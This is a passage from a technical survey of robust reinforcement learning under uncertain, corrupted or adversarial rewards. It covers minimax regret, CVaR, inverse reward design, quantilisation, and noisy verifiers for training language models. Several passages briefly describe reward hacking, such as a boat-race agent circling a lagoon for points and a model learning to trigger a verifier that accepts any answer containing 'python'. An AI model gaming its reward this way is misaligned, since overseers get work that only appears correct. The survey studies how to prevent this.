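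In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), they give a better shortcut that uses nondominated policies, meaning those that are optimal for at least one reward in U. Only these policies can be the benchmark in the regret formula, so a designer who knows them all can replace the yes-or-no variables with a small linear programme for each policy. Their πWitness algorithm finds nondominated policies by changing one action in one state of a known policy and searching for a reward under which the changed policy beats every policy found so far.

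Computation time depends mostly on how many independent numbers define the reward. In random MDPs with 64 states, a reward with two parameters gave about 2 nondominated policies on average, and the search took about a second. With eight parameters there were about 6,100, and the search took more than 22 hours. A partial list is often enough. If the best policy on the list is always within δ of the true optimum, the policy computed from the list has a worst-case regret within 2δ of the minimum. For MDPs with 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took under two hours, after which each regret calculation took less than half a second. Because the full list is usually too long to be useful, Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, later added and pruned policies while the user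 was still answering questions about the reward.

### Choosing which rewards to ask about

Those questions originally motivated the work. The user answers queries of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?", and each answer halves the interval for one reward. A simple strategy is to ask about the widest interval. Regan and Boutilier's strategy first multiplies each width by the share of time that the current minimax-regret policy, or the policy against which its regret is largest, spends in that state-action pair. There is therefore no reason to ask about a wide interval in a state that neither policy visits.

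In 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, the weighted strategy reduced the worst regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two for each of the 50 rewards. By then, the combined length of the intervals was still 68% of its starting value. Asking about the widest interval reduced that length to 16% but lowered regret more slowly. A policy can therefore be provably optimal even when most of the reward function is not known precisely.

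Regan and Boutilier also simulated a data centre that divides resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs. When they used regret to choose questions, it fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs. Questions chosen using the max-min policy covered 68%. Surprisingly, the regret-based questions soon led to better worst-case returns, even though the max-min policy optimises worst-case return. Regret's advantage for elicitation assumes truthful answers, since one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward from U.

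Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) apply the same criterion to uncertain environments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They consider a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always goes there gets nearly the maximum return in training. They prove that ordinary training to within ε of the best average return can produce this behaviour if mazes with the cheese elsewhere make up at most a fraction ε of the training set. If an adversary instead picks the mazes to maximise regret, a policy within ε of the minimax regret is also within ε of optimal for every mix of mazes the adversary could pick. This is because the mouse sees the maze, so some policy is optimal in all of them and the minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in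 any maze.

An adversary that minimises the return does not give the same protection, because it can concentrate on mazes where even the best policy earns little. In experiments, the regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced a mouse that ignored the cheese. The result also assumes that the reward signal is correct in the unusual mazes, so it concerns learning the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) comes closer to addressing misspecified rewards. It suggests minimising the worst regret when the designer does not know how strongly the proxy reward correlates with the true one, but leaves this for future work and identifies estimating occupancies as the main obstacle.

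### Percentiles of the return

Neither max-min nor minimax regret takes into account how likely each reward is. If the designer has a probability distribution over rewards, the agent can instead maximise the return that it will reach with, say, 95% probability. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied this criterion and found that some forms of it are efficiently solvable and others highly intractable. For a confidence level of 1 − ε, the agent chooses an occupancy μ and a number y to

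maximise y, subject to Pr( ⟨μ, R⟩ ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − ε and the flow constraints

where R is the random reward function. The agent does not know R, but it stays fixed over time.

Suppose R is Gaussian with mean r and covariance matrix Σ. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so the return has mean ⟨μ, r⟩ and variance μᵀΣμ. Its standard deviation can also be written as the norm ‖Σ^½μ‖. If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, then

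Pr( ⟨μ, R⟩ ≥ y ) = Φ( (⟨μ, r⟩ − y) / ‖Σ^½μ‖ )

For this to be at least 1 − ε, the fraction inside Φ must be at least Φ⁻¹(1 − ε). Solving for y shows that the agent should

maximise ⟨μ, r⟩ − Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) ‖Σ^½μ‖

This is the mean return minus a penalty on the occupancy measure, the same kind of penalty that some coupled sets produce. The penalty is heaviest for policies that concentrate on rewards the designer knows poorly. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Chance Constrained Optimization* state that the constraint is a convex second-order cone constraint only if the confidence level is at least one half. Below that level, the penalty's multiplier is negative, so the agent would seek out uncertainty.

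In the two-action example, let the errors be independent with a standard deviation of 0.3 each. The multiplier for 95% confidence is 1.645, so the agent maximises

1.1p + 0.8(1 − p) − 1.645 × 0.3 × √(p² + (1 − p)²)

With the best choice, p ≈ 0.74, the agent earns at least 0.635 with 95% probability, compared with 0.607 if it always takes the first action. Mixing helps because independent errors partly cancel. If the errors always had the same sign and size, mixing would not reduce the variance, and the agent would always take the first action.

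The Gaussian assumption matters a good deal. In *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022) assume the designer knows only the mean and covariance of R. The objective keeps its form, but the multiplier becomes √((1 − ε)/ε), which is 4.36 at 95%. In the example, the agent then takes the first action with probability 0.58 and can count on only 0.04. The other assumptions they consider can make the problem much harder to solve. For instance, if the designer also knows that rewards are never negative, the second-order cone programme becomes a copositive one, which is far harder in general.

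*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty of this type with a reward inferred from demonstrations. The agent knows the rewards in a small grid quite precisely except for one tile, whose prior has a standard deviation of 10. Crossing the tile has a mean value of 8.0 and going around it has 5.2, so an agent that maximises the mean crosses. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, and the agent goes around.

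### Inverse reward design

The criteria based on probabilities need a distribution over rewards, which a designer who has written down one reward function may not have. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) derive the distribution from the reward function itself in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat this function as a proxy that gives evidence of what the designer wants, and assume that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind.

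They write the reward of a trajectory as w·φ, where φ counts features such as steps on grass and w gives each feature a weight. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts when an agent pursues the proxy w̃ in the training environment. The probability that a designer with true weights w chooses w̃ is then proportional to exp(c w·φ̃), where a larger c means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(c w·φ̃) / Z(w)

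where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have chosen.

Suppose the training environment contains grass and dirt but no lava. The lava count in φ̃ is zero for every possible proxy, so the weight on lava has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w), and its posterior is the same as its prior. Even if the designer's formula gives lava a weight of zero, the agent learns nothing from this about whether lava is harmful.

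Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited number of proxies or treat the proxy's behaviour as c expert demonstrations and apply inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. To plan, the agent samples weights from the posterior and picks the trajectory with the best worst-case reward across those samples. In simulated grids where lava appears only at test time, this agent entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally, even when it received only 50 noisy measurements of each cell and had no feature for lava. When the designer attached rewards to the output of a terrain classifier, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

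The worst case can be taken over a whole trajectory, with one set of weights throughout, or separately at each step. The per-step version is over-cautious in the same way as a rectangular set, but it worked substantially better in their preliminary tests. They attribute this to small samples, which may include some weights that penalise lava and others that penalise another terrain, but none that penalise both. The extra pessimism can thus compensate for a crude approximation of the posterior.

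They also found that the result depends on where the reward scale has its zero. In the two-action example with intervals, if the agent measures both rewards relative to the second action, the worst case is 0.6 − 1.3 = −0.7 for the first action and 0 for the second, so it picks the second. If it measures them relative to the first, it picks the first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the starting state, the average features seen in training, and the logarithm of the summed exponentiated rewards of all trajectories. The last is a smooth version of the maximum, so subtracting it comes close to minimax regret. The training features worked best, probably because the test grids usually allowed a route much like those in training.

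The designers in these experiments were simulated, and the error model assumes that they make no systematic mistakes. The method also needs a prior that gives weight to a reward close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops the restriction to linear true rewards but still requires a prior and a workable approximation of the posterior. Risk-averse planning also cannot distinguish an unknown danger from an unknown benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their agent would avoid a giant pot of gold too, and they expect it will have to ask the designer further questions.

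### Conditional value at risk

The worst of several thousand sampled rewards may be extremely unlikely, and a larger sample makes the worst one even lower. Using a percentile instead avoids this problem but ignores how low the rewards below it are. Suppose the nominal rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 are correct with probability 0.9, and that with probability 0.1 the first action earns −1. At 85% confidence, the first action has a percentile value of 1.1, and this would not change if the −1 were −100.

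Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst cases. For the worst 15%, the first action has a CVaR of (0.1 × −1 + 0.05 × 1.1)/0.15 = −0.3, so the agent takes the second action and earns 0.8. For a Gaussian return, CVaR is again the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, but for the worst 5% the multiple is 2.06 instead of 1.645.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, optimise CVaR over a posterior on rewards. Optimising a percentile is NP-hard for general reward distributions, but CVaR needs only a linear programme. For sampled rewards r¹, …, rᴺ with probabilities pᵢ and the worst fraction ε, the agent chooses an occupancy μ and a number σ to

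maximise σ − (1/ε) Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, σ − ⟨μ, rⁱ⟩)

subject to the flow constraints. The best σ is the percentile at which the tail begins.

One can also compute CVaR by giving the sampled rewards new probabilities qᵢ that make the average return as low as possible, with no qᵢ larger than pᵢ/ε. In the example, the bad reward can receive at most 0.1/0.15 = 2/3 of the weight, and the first action's average is then −0.3, as before. Maximising CVaR therefore means solving a reward-robust MDP whose set U contains every weighted average of the sampled rewards that these probabilities allow. This set is usually coupled, and the posterior determines its shape. But a reward with zero posterior probability gets zero weight, however small ε is.

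Brown and colleagues maximise a weighted average of expected return and CVaR. In one test, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts, and neglecting an ageing machine is usually cheap but occasionally very costly. The policy with the best expected return never replaced parts. The policy with the best CVaR always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. Policies that balanced the two objectives gave up little expected return and did much better in the worst outcomes.

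In a second test, the agent saw one demonstration that avoided red cells but did not show how bad they were. The policy with the best CVaR took a short cut through a red cell, because under some of the sampled rewards the white cells on the longer route were nearly as bad. When Brown and colleagues measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoided red altogether. Both versions did better than a max-min method and a risk-neutral one, but the test rewards came from the same posterior the agent had optimised against, so we learn little from the comparison about what happens when the posterior is wrong.

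*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that an agent measured against a demonstrator can depart from the demonstration where posterior uncertainty is low and stay close to it elsewhere. It also extends the approach to policy-gradient training, which does not require a linear programme over all states.

All of these agents are averse to uncertainty about the reward, but not to bad luck in the transitions, because ⟨μ, r⟩ already averages over the transitions. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) argues that this is reasonable when the objective is a sum over many separate instances, such as the inventory costs of many products. Luck then largely averages out, but a wrong parameter affects every instance.

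*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the agent update a posterior over both transitions and rewards as it gathers data, and applies CVaR to that posterior. Its Bellman update converges like those for rectangular sets.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) replaces the single distribution with a credal set, a set of distributions that might be correct. The paper's agents plan routes from a fixed dataset that covers the safe cells well but contains only a few observations of a hazardous cell on a short cut. An agent that maximised CVaR under its single best estimate took the unsafe route when it had few observations of that cell, because its estimate did not yet reflect the danger. The agent with the credal set avoided the short cut throughout, at first because it had too little data about the cell and later because it had enough to estimate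 how often crashes happen there.

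## Learning when rewards are corrupted or chosen by an opponent

The max-min, regret and percentile criteria are ways to choose a policy in advance. An agent that learns as it acts may instead face a new reward function in every episode, or receive altered versions of the true rewards. No agent can then guarantee a good return, because an opponent who can choose any reward can make every reward zero. Researchers therefore compare the agent with the best fixed policy over the same run, or study how fast its losses grow with the amount of corruption.

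### Rewards that change from round to round

A shop manager may know how orders affect stock levels, while prices and storage costs change from week to week. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) models this as an MDP with known transitions in which an opponent picks a new reward function at every step. The agent sees the whole reward function, but only after acting. Its regret over T steps is the total reward of the best stationary policy, chosen with hindsight, minus its own total reward. Low regret does not imply a high return, because even the best stationary policy may earn little.

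Suppose two actions earn 0.5 and 1 in the first round, and their rewards then alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). An agent that always takes the action with the higher total reward so far earns nothing from the second round on, because that action is always about to earn 0. Always taking the same action, whichever it was, would have earned about 0.5 per round. If the agent instead makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(0.1 × its total reward so far), the probabilities stay within 0.013 of one half and the agent earns about 0.49 per round.

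In an MDP one could apply this rule to whole policies, but 10 states with 5 actions each already allow almost ten million deterministic policies. Even-Dar and colleagues run a separate copy of the rule in each state, and feed it the long-run value of each action under the current policy in place of the immediate reward. The average regret per step is then at most

4τ²√(log|A| / T) + √(3τ log|A| / T) + 4τ/T

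where |A| is the number of actions and τ, the mixing time, measures how long an earlier policy continues to affect where the agent is. The number of states does not appear. Gradual change has a second benefit here. After a switch of policy, the agent needs time to reach the states where the new policy would spend most of its time, so an agent that switched abruptly at every step might never collect the rewards that its calculations assume.

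### Entropy as a brake on policy change

Zimin and Neu (2013), in *Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search*, apply the exponential rule to occupancy measures. The agent acts in episodes of L steps, and for each episode the opponent picks a loss function ℓₜ with values between 0 and 1 (a loss is a reward with its sign changed). After episode t, the agent moves from its occupancy μₜ to

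μₜ₊₁ = argmin over μ of η⟨μ, ℓₜ⟩ + D(μ‖μₜ)

where D is the KL divergence between occupancies and η is a step size. An occupancy here gives the probability of visiting each state-action pair during an episode, so its entries add up to L. To compute the update, the agent multiplies each μₜ(s, a) by exp(−ηℓₜ(s, a)) and then finds the nearest occupancy that satisfies the flow constraints. With a single state, this is the rule from the two-action example.

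If the agent sees every loss after each episode, its regret over T episodes satisfies

Regret ≤ ηLT + (L/η) log(|S||A|/L)

The first term arises because the agent always responds to the opponent one episode late. The multiplication lowers each entry of μₜ by at most a fraction η, so using the old occupancy instead of the new one adds at most ηL to the regret per episode. The second term bounds the divergence between the best policy's occupancy and the starting one, divided by η. A smaller step size reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting η = √(log(|S||A|/L)/T) makes them equal, and the regret is then at most 2L√(T log(|S||A|/L)).

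Entropy enters through D, which keeps successive policies close, with D(μₜ‖μₜ₊₁) never exceeding η²L/2. Combining the updates shows that μₜ₊₁ minimises the total loss so far plus D(μ‖μ₁)/η. Relative to the average loss per episode, this penalty has weight 1/(ηt), so β in the KL-regularised objective corresponds to ηt and grows with every episode. The penalty therefore does not keep the final policy random, and if the reward never changes, the policy approaches the ordinary optimum for that reward. An agent that receives the boat game's score in every episode would learn to circle the lagoon, and its regret, measured by the score, would be low.

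Often the agent sees only the losses of the state-action pairs it visits. Zimin and Neu then estimate the losses by dividing each observed loss by the probability of visiting that pair and using zero for the others. These estimates are correct on average, but the regret bound rises to 2√(L|S||A|T log(|S||A|/L)). With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, the bound is 0.4% of the largest possible total loss if the agent sees every loss, and 2.8% if it sees only the losses of the pairs it visits.

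An agent that does not know the transitions cannot compute the probability of a visit. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the highest probability under any transition function consistent with the data. Its regret is of order L|S|√(|A|T), which is √|S| times the best known lower bound. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, November 2026) closed this gap. It adds a logarithmic barrier to the entropy, which keeps the relative change in every entry of the occupancy measure small, and it spreads each observed loss over the updates in later episodes. So far the benefit is limited to extremely long runs, because the bound has a second term, proportional to L²|S|³|A|² max(|S||A|, L²), that does not depend on T. For the MDP with 100 states,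 this term exceeds 10¹², whereas regret over a million episodes cannot exceed 10⁷.

The opponent in all these results controls only the rewards. In *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (2004), the first version of their work, Even-Dar and colleagues showed that the problem becomes computationally hard if the transitions change too. In *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour explain that this is difficult because a fixed policy no longer has a fixed occupancy measure. The regret can then grow exponentially with episode length. If the opponent controls the transitions at only a few fixed steps, the regret is exponential only in the number of those steps.

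### Corrupted reward channels

An agent may have low regret on the rewards it observes and still do badly on the true ones. Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can have a useful guarantee if every corruption is possible, so they look for assumptions that rule some corruptions out. Their main assumption is that at most q states are corrupt, though the errors in those states can be any size.

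Even under this assumption, an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can have high regret. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of environments in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, high rewards are common and at most two states are corrupt. A Bayesian agent explores, then settles in the state with the highest expected true reward. For nearly every prior, however, the class contains another environment that produces the same observations but has the lowest possible true reward in that state. With n risky states, the agent's worst-case average regret approaches 1 − 1/n, as it does for an agent that maximises the observed reward.

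Better data can solve the problem even when better inference can't. An ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only by being there, so no other observation can contradict a corrupt reading. Other agents can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for instance when a person in the laboratory evaluates what happened in the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can learn the true reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. At most q of those observations are wrong, so a majority vote gives the right answer. The proof covers sensor faults that depend on where the agent is, but not an evaluator who makes the same mistake everywhere, because most of the observations could then be wrong.

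### Quantilisation

When cross-checking is impossible, Everitt and colleagues turn to quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor had proposed in 2016. The agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. Suppose that q of the N states are corrupt and that, for any δ, at least (1 − δ)N states reach the threshold. The agent then picks a corrupt state with probability at most q/((1 − δ)N), so its expected true reward per step is at least

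δ [ 1 − q/((1 − δ)N) ]

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which guarantees (1 − √(q/N))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the guarantee is about 0.94 out of a possible 1. Randomising helps for the same reason as in a reward-robust MDP.

The result depends heavily on what the agent randomises over. In one of their examples, a single action leads to a good state with a reward just below 1, while many actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A softmax policy makes each action's probability proportional to an exponential of its value, as an entropy bonus does. It spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state because most actions lead there. A quantiliser randomises over the two states instead, so it ends up in the good one half the time. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies can fail in the same way as softmax if most of them get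 their reward from the same corrupt state.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles, with one corrupt tile and up to four good tiles whose true reward was 0.9. With four good tiles, a quantiliser with δ = 0.8 earned an average true reward of 0.77, compared with 0.11 for softmax Q-learning and 0.01 for ordinary Q-learning. With only one good tile, the quantiliser earned between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on δ, and results varied widely from run to run.

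Quantilisation therefore needs good outcomes to outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues think the boat race may meet this condition, since circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning and a slightly lower threshold would admit many winning policies, but they did not test this. Their version of quantilisation for MDPs where the agent cannot stay in one state has to estimate the value of every stationary policy, so it is not practical as it stands.

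### Correcting random noise

Random errors are easier to handle than a corrupt state because the agent can learn their statistics. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, assume that the agent observes one reward level in place of another with a fixed probability, and collect these probabilities in a confusion matrix C. Multiplying the list of reward levels by the inverse of C gives corrected rewards that equal the true rewards on average.

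Suppose the true reward is 0 or 1, and a sensor misreads a true 1 as 0 with probability 0.2 and a true 0 as 1 with probability 0.1. The corrected rewards are 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 for a reading of 1 and −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14 for a reading of 0. Their average is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 when the true reward is 1, and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 when it is 0. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these rewards converges to the optimal policy. However, the corrected rewards vary more, and the bound on the number of samples rises by a factor of 1/det(C)², where C is the matrix of the sensor's reading probabilities. Here det(C) = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the bound roughly doubles. If both error rates were 0.45, the determinant would be 0.1 and the bound would rise by a factor of 100.

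In this example, the agent could find the best policy without any correction. The average reading is 0.1 + 0.7r, and the entries of a discounted occupancy measure add up to 1, so every policy's return becomes 0.1 + 0.7⟨μ, r⟩ and the ranking of policies stays the same. With three or more reward levels, the ranking may change. If a sensor reads a reward of 1 as 10 half the time and always reads 5 correctly, the lower reward has the higher average reading.

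Wang and colleagues also estimate C when the agent does not know it, by inferring the true reward of each state-action pair from repeated readings. Training with corrected rewards raised the average score of PPO, a standard algorithm, on five Atari games by about 80% at error rates of 10% and 30%. The estimate requires deterministic true rewards, and it would not detect the short-circuited sensor in the shower, whose readings all agree. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the method to a more general kind of confusion matrix but still assumes that the noise depends only on the true reward.

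### Noisy verifiers for language models

Developers now train many language models with a verifier, such as a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs unit tests on generated code. The verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0, and it sometimes rewards wrong answers and rejects correct ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) combines these errors in the number J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates and equals the determinant in the sensor example. Training typically compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question, which cancels the constant part of the noise and leaves the learning signal multiplied by J. In the paper's analysis, noise mainly slows learning when J is positive and reverses it when J is negative. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced the predicted boundary at zero.

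In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used deliberately corrupted rewards to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write code. Its score stayed within one percentage point of the clean result at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. A Llama model was less tolerant in one of the 58 studies surveyed in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). It collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

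Gupta and Joshi also find that random errors lower the final accuracy, and do not merely delay it, when training has a fixed budget or includes a KL penalty. The effect of the penalty follows from the objective. Multiplying the reward by J gives

J⟨μ, r⟩ − (1/β) KL

which has the same optimum as ⟨μ, r⟩ − (1/(βJ)) KL. At J = 0.4 the penalty is in effect 2.5 times as heavy, so the best policy lies closer to the reference. (Some algorithms also divide the signal by its standard deviation, which changes the factor.) A KL penalty tuned for a clean verifier is thus too strong for a noisy one, if the noise is random.

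Errors that the model can learn to trigger do far more damage. In a controlled arithmetic task that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. J is a poor indicator of this risk, because a trigger that is rare at the start of training hardly affects the average error rate. The same problem limits corrections based on a confusion matrix. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) notes that these corrections can remove the bias from training when the error rates are known, but that one correction cannot fit a verifier whose error rates differ between languages. Error rates can also change during training. One verifier in the survey correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

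### Corruption budgets

An adversary may also alter the rewards deliberately. An agent that cannot predict the alterations can still limit the harm if their total size is small. Suppose the adversary fixes the alterations before the agent acts, and let C be the sum, over all episodes, of the largest change they make to any policy's return. If an algorithm such as Zimin and Neu's has regret R on the altered rewards, its regret on the true rewards is at most R + 2C, because replacing the altered rewards with the true ones can raise the best policy's total return by at most C and lower the agent's by at most C.

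Schlisselberg and colleagues cite work from 2021 and 2022 showing that regret of order √K + C over K episodes is achievable and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. Here C is the corruption budget, which covers changes to both rewards and transitions, so the error due to corruption grows in proportion to the budget. A 2019 algorithm had a bound of order C√K + C². With 10,000 episodes and C = 100, the newer expression is 200 and the older one 20,000, ignoring other factors. If the agent is instead evaluated on the altered rewards, as Even-Dar and colleagues do, only changes to the transitions add to the regret.

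A corruption budget C suits occasional tampering. A mistaken reward formula is wrong in every episode, so C grows in proportion to the number of episodes K, and the bound on average regret does not shrink as K increases. Schlisselberg and colleagues point out that one badly corrupted state is enough to cause this.

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assume that the attacker changed the rewards as little as possible to make one chosen policy optimal. Only some true reward functions could have led to the poisoned one in this way. The defender takes these as its uncertainty set and solves a robust planning problem, maximising its return under the worst of them.

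A robust planner normally starts with more information. In the setting of Gadot and colleagues, the agent knows the nominal reward and the radius within which the true reward lies. A learner with corrupted data has to construct both. Suppose it averages n(s, a) readings for each state-action pair, and that tampering has changed all the readings together by at most C. Apart from sampling noise, the average for a pair is wrong by at most C/n(s, a), but the adversary cannot cause the largest possible error in every pair at once. The errors satisfy

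Σ n(s, a) |Δr(s, a)| ≤ C

This is a coupled uncertainty set centred on the averages, and it allows the largest errors where the agent has the fewest readings.

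## From a set of possible rewards to a penalty on the policy

When an adversary has altered a learner's readings by at most C in total, the worst of the possible errors is easy to find. Lowering the estimate for a pair by one unit uses up n(s, a) of the budget and costs the agent μ(s, a). The adversary therefore does best to spend the whole budget on the pair where μ(s, a)/n(s, a) is largest, and the agent should

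maximise ⟨μ, r⟩ − C max μ(s, a)/n(s, a)

The problem no longer includes an adversary. The agent maximises the nominal return minus a penalty on its own occupancy measure, and the penalty is largest for policies that spend a lot of time on state-action pairs with few readings. Every reward-robust MDP can be rewritten this way. For many common sets of possible rewards, the penalty has a formula simple enough for a learning algorithm to use instead of searching for the worst reward.

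### The worst case as a support function

Let D be the set of possible errors, so that U contains r − Δr for every Δr in D. For a fixed policy with occupancy μ, the guaranteed return is

min over r' in U of ⟨μ, r'⟩ = min over Δr in D of [ ⟨μ, r⟩ − ⟨μ, Δr⟩ ]

The nominal return ⟨μ, r⟩ does not depend on Δr, so it can move outside the minimum. Minimising −⟨μ, Δr⟩ is the same as maximising ⟨μ, Δr⟩ and changing the sign, which gives

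⟨μ, r⟩ − max over Δr in D of ⟨μ, Δr⟩ = ⟨μ, r⟩ − σ_D(μ)

where σ_D is the support function of D. This holds for any closed and bounded set, coupled or not. The penalty is a maximum of linear functions and so is convex in μ, which means that the agent still has a concave function to maximise over the polytope of occupancies. The penalty that came out of the Gaussian percentile criterion, Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)‖Σ^½μ‖, is a case of the same formula. It is the support function of an ellipsoid, so at confidence levels above one half the percentile criterion solves a reward-robust MDP with ellipsoidal errors.

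If the set is s-rectangular, D is a product of separate sets Dₛ, one for each state. Write πₛ for the action probabilities in state s. Since μ(s, a) = μ(s)π(a|s), the maximum splits into one maximum per state:

σ_D(μ) = Σₛ μ(s) σ_Dₛ(πₛ)

Each state now has its own penalty on the action probabilities, which counts in proportion to the time the agent spends there. This is the form of the KL-regularised objective, with σ_Dₛ(πₛ) in place of the weighted divergence. The robust Bellman update loses its inner minimum and becomes

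v(s) ← max over πₛ of Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s'|s, a) v(s') ] − σ_Dₛ(πₛ)

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) proved the equivalence in this per-state form in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, and the 2023 version added learning algorithms. Their proof uses values instead of occupancies. The robust value function of a policy is the largest v for which v(s) never exceeds the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for every reward in U. Each state therefore has one inequality per reward, but they all hold if the one for the worst reward does, and the worst reward lowers the right-hand side by exactly the support function. (They add errors to the nominal reward instead of subtracting them as here, so their penalty is σ(−πₛ).) Derman and colleagues note that similar results were already well established in supervised learning,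 for instance for support vector machines, which can be viewed as single-step MDPs.

The equality holds for every policy, not just the best one. A designer can therefore audit a policy trained in some other way by computing its nominal return and subtracting the penalty σ_D(μ).

### Norm balls within a state

The support function has a simple formula when the errors lie in a ball. Let ‖x‖ₚ be the p-norm, (Σ |xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and suppose that the errors in state s satisfy ‖Δrₛ‖ₚ ≤ αₛ. Hölder's inequality states that ⟨x, y⟩ ≤ ‖x‖ₚ‖y‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and for every y some x achieves equality. The largest loss is therefore

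σ_Dₛ(πₛ) = αₛ ‖πₛ‖_q

If each reward may be wrong by up to αₛ independently of the others, then p = ∞ and q = 1. Probabilities add up to 1, so the penalty is the constant αₛ and does not affect the choice between actions in that state. If the absolute errors may add up to at most αₛ, then p = 1 and q = ∞, and the penalty is αₛ times the largest probability. With αₛ = 0.5, these two cases give the two sets from the earlier two-action example.

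The case p = 2 limits the square root of the summed squared errors. With a radius of 0.5 and nominal rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, an agent that takes the first action with probability p should maximise

1.1p + 0.8(1 − p) − 0.5 √(p² + (1 − p)²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.3 = 0.5(2p − 1)/√(p² + (1 − p)²), so p is about 0.73. The agent is then guaranteed 0.63, compared with 0.60 if it always takes the first action. The worst errors for this policy lower the first reward by 0.47 and the second by 0.17. Both rewards fall to 0.63, so the agent gains nothing by shifting towards either action.

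With a radius below 0.3, the agent does best to take the first action every time. Even if the adversary spends its whole budget on that action, the reward stays above 0.8. Randomising begins to pay only when the radius exceeds the gap between the two nominal rewards, and from there the best probability is

p = ½ + 0.15/√(2α² − 0.09)

which equals 1 at α = 0.3 and falls to 0.61 at α = 1.

The same pattern holds with more actions. Let Q(a) be the nominal reward of an action plus the discounted value of what follows. Against a predictable adversary of this kind, every action the agent uses must be worth the same after the worst errors, and this common worth is the guaranteed value v. The errors are then Q(a) − v for the actions in use, so v solves

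Σₐ max(0, Q(a) − v)² = α²

and the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to max(0, Q(a) − v). In the example, 0.47² + 0.17² is 0.25, as it should be. The agent never takes an action whose nominal value is below the guarantee, whereas an entropy bonus gives every action some probability.

The penalty also fits into policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its return. Derman and colleagues show that subtracting αₛ π(a|s)/‖πₛ‖ from the estimated robust value of each action is enough, so the penalty is larger for actions the agent is already more likely to take. All the data can come from the nominal environment. Earlier robust methods for deep reinforcement learning had to draw samples from several versions of the environment, which limited them to a finite set of possible environments.

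Derman and colleagues also find matching reward sets for standard entropy and KL penalties, but those sets change with the policy. A norm ball is fixed in advance, and its guarantee is easier to interpret.

### A budget shared across states

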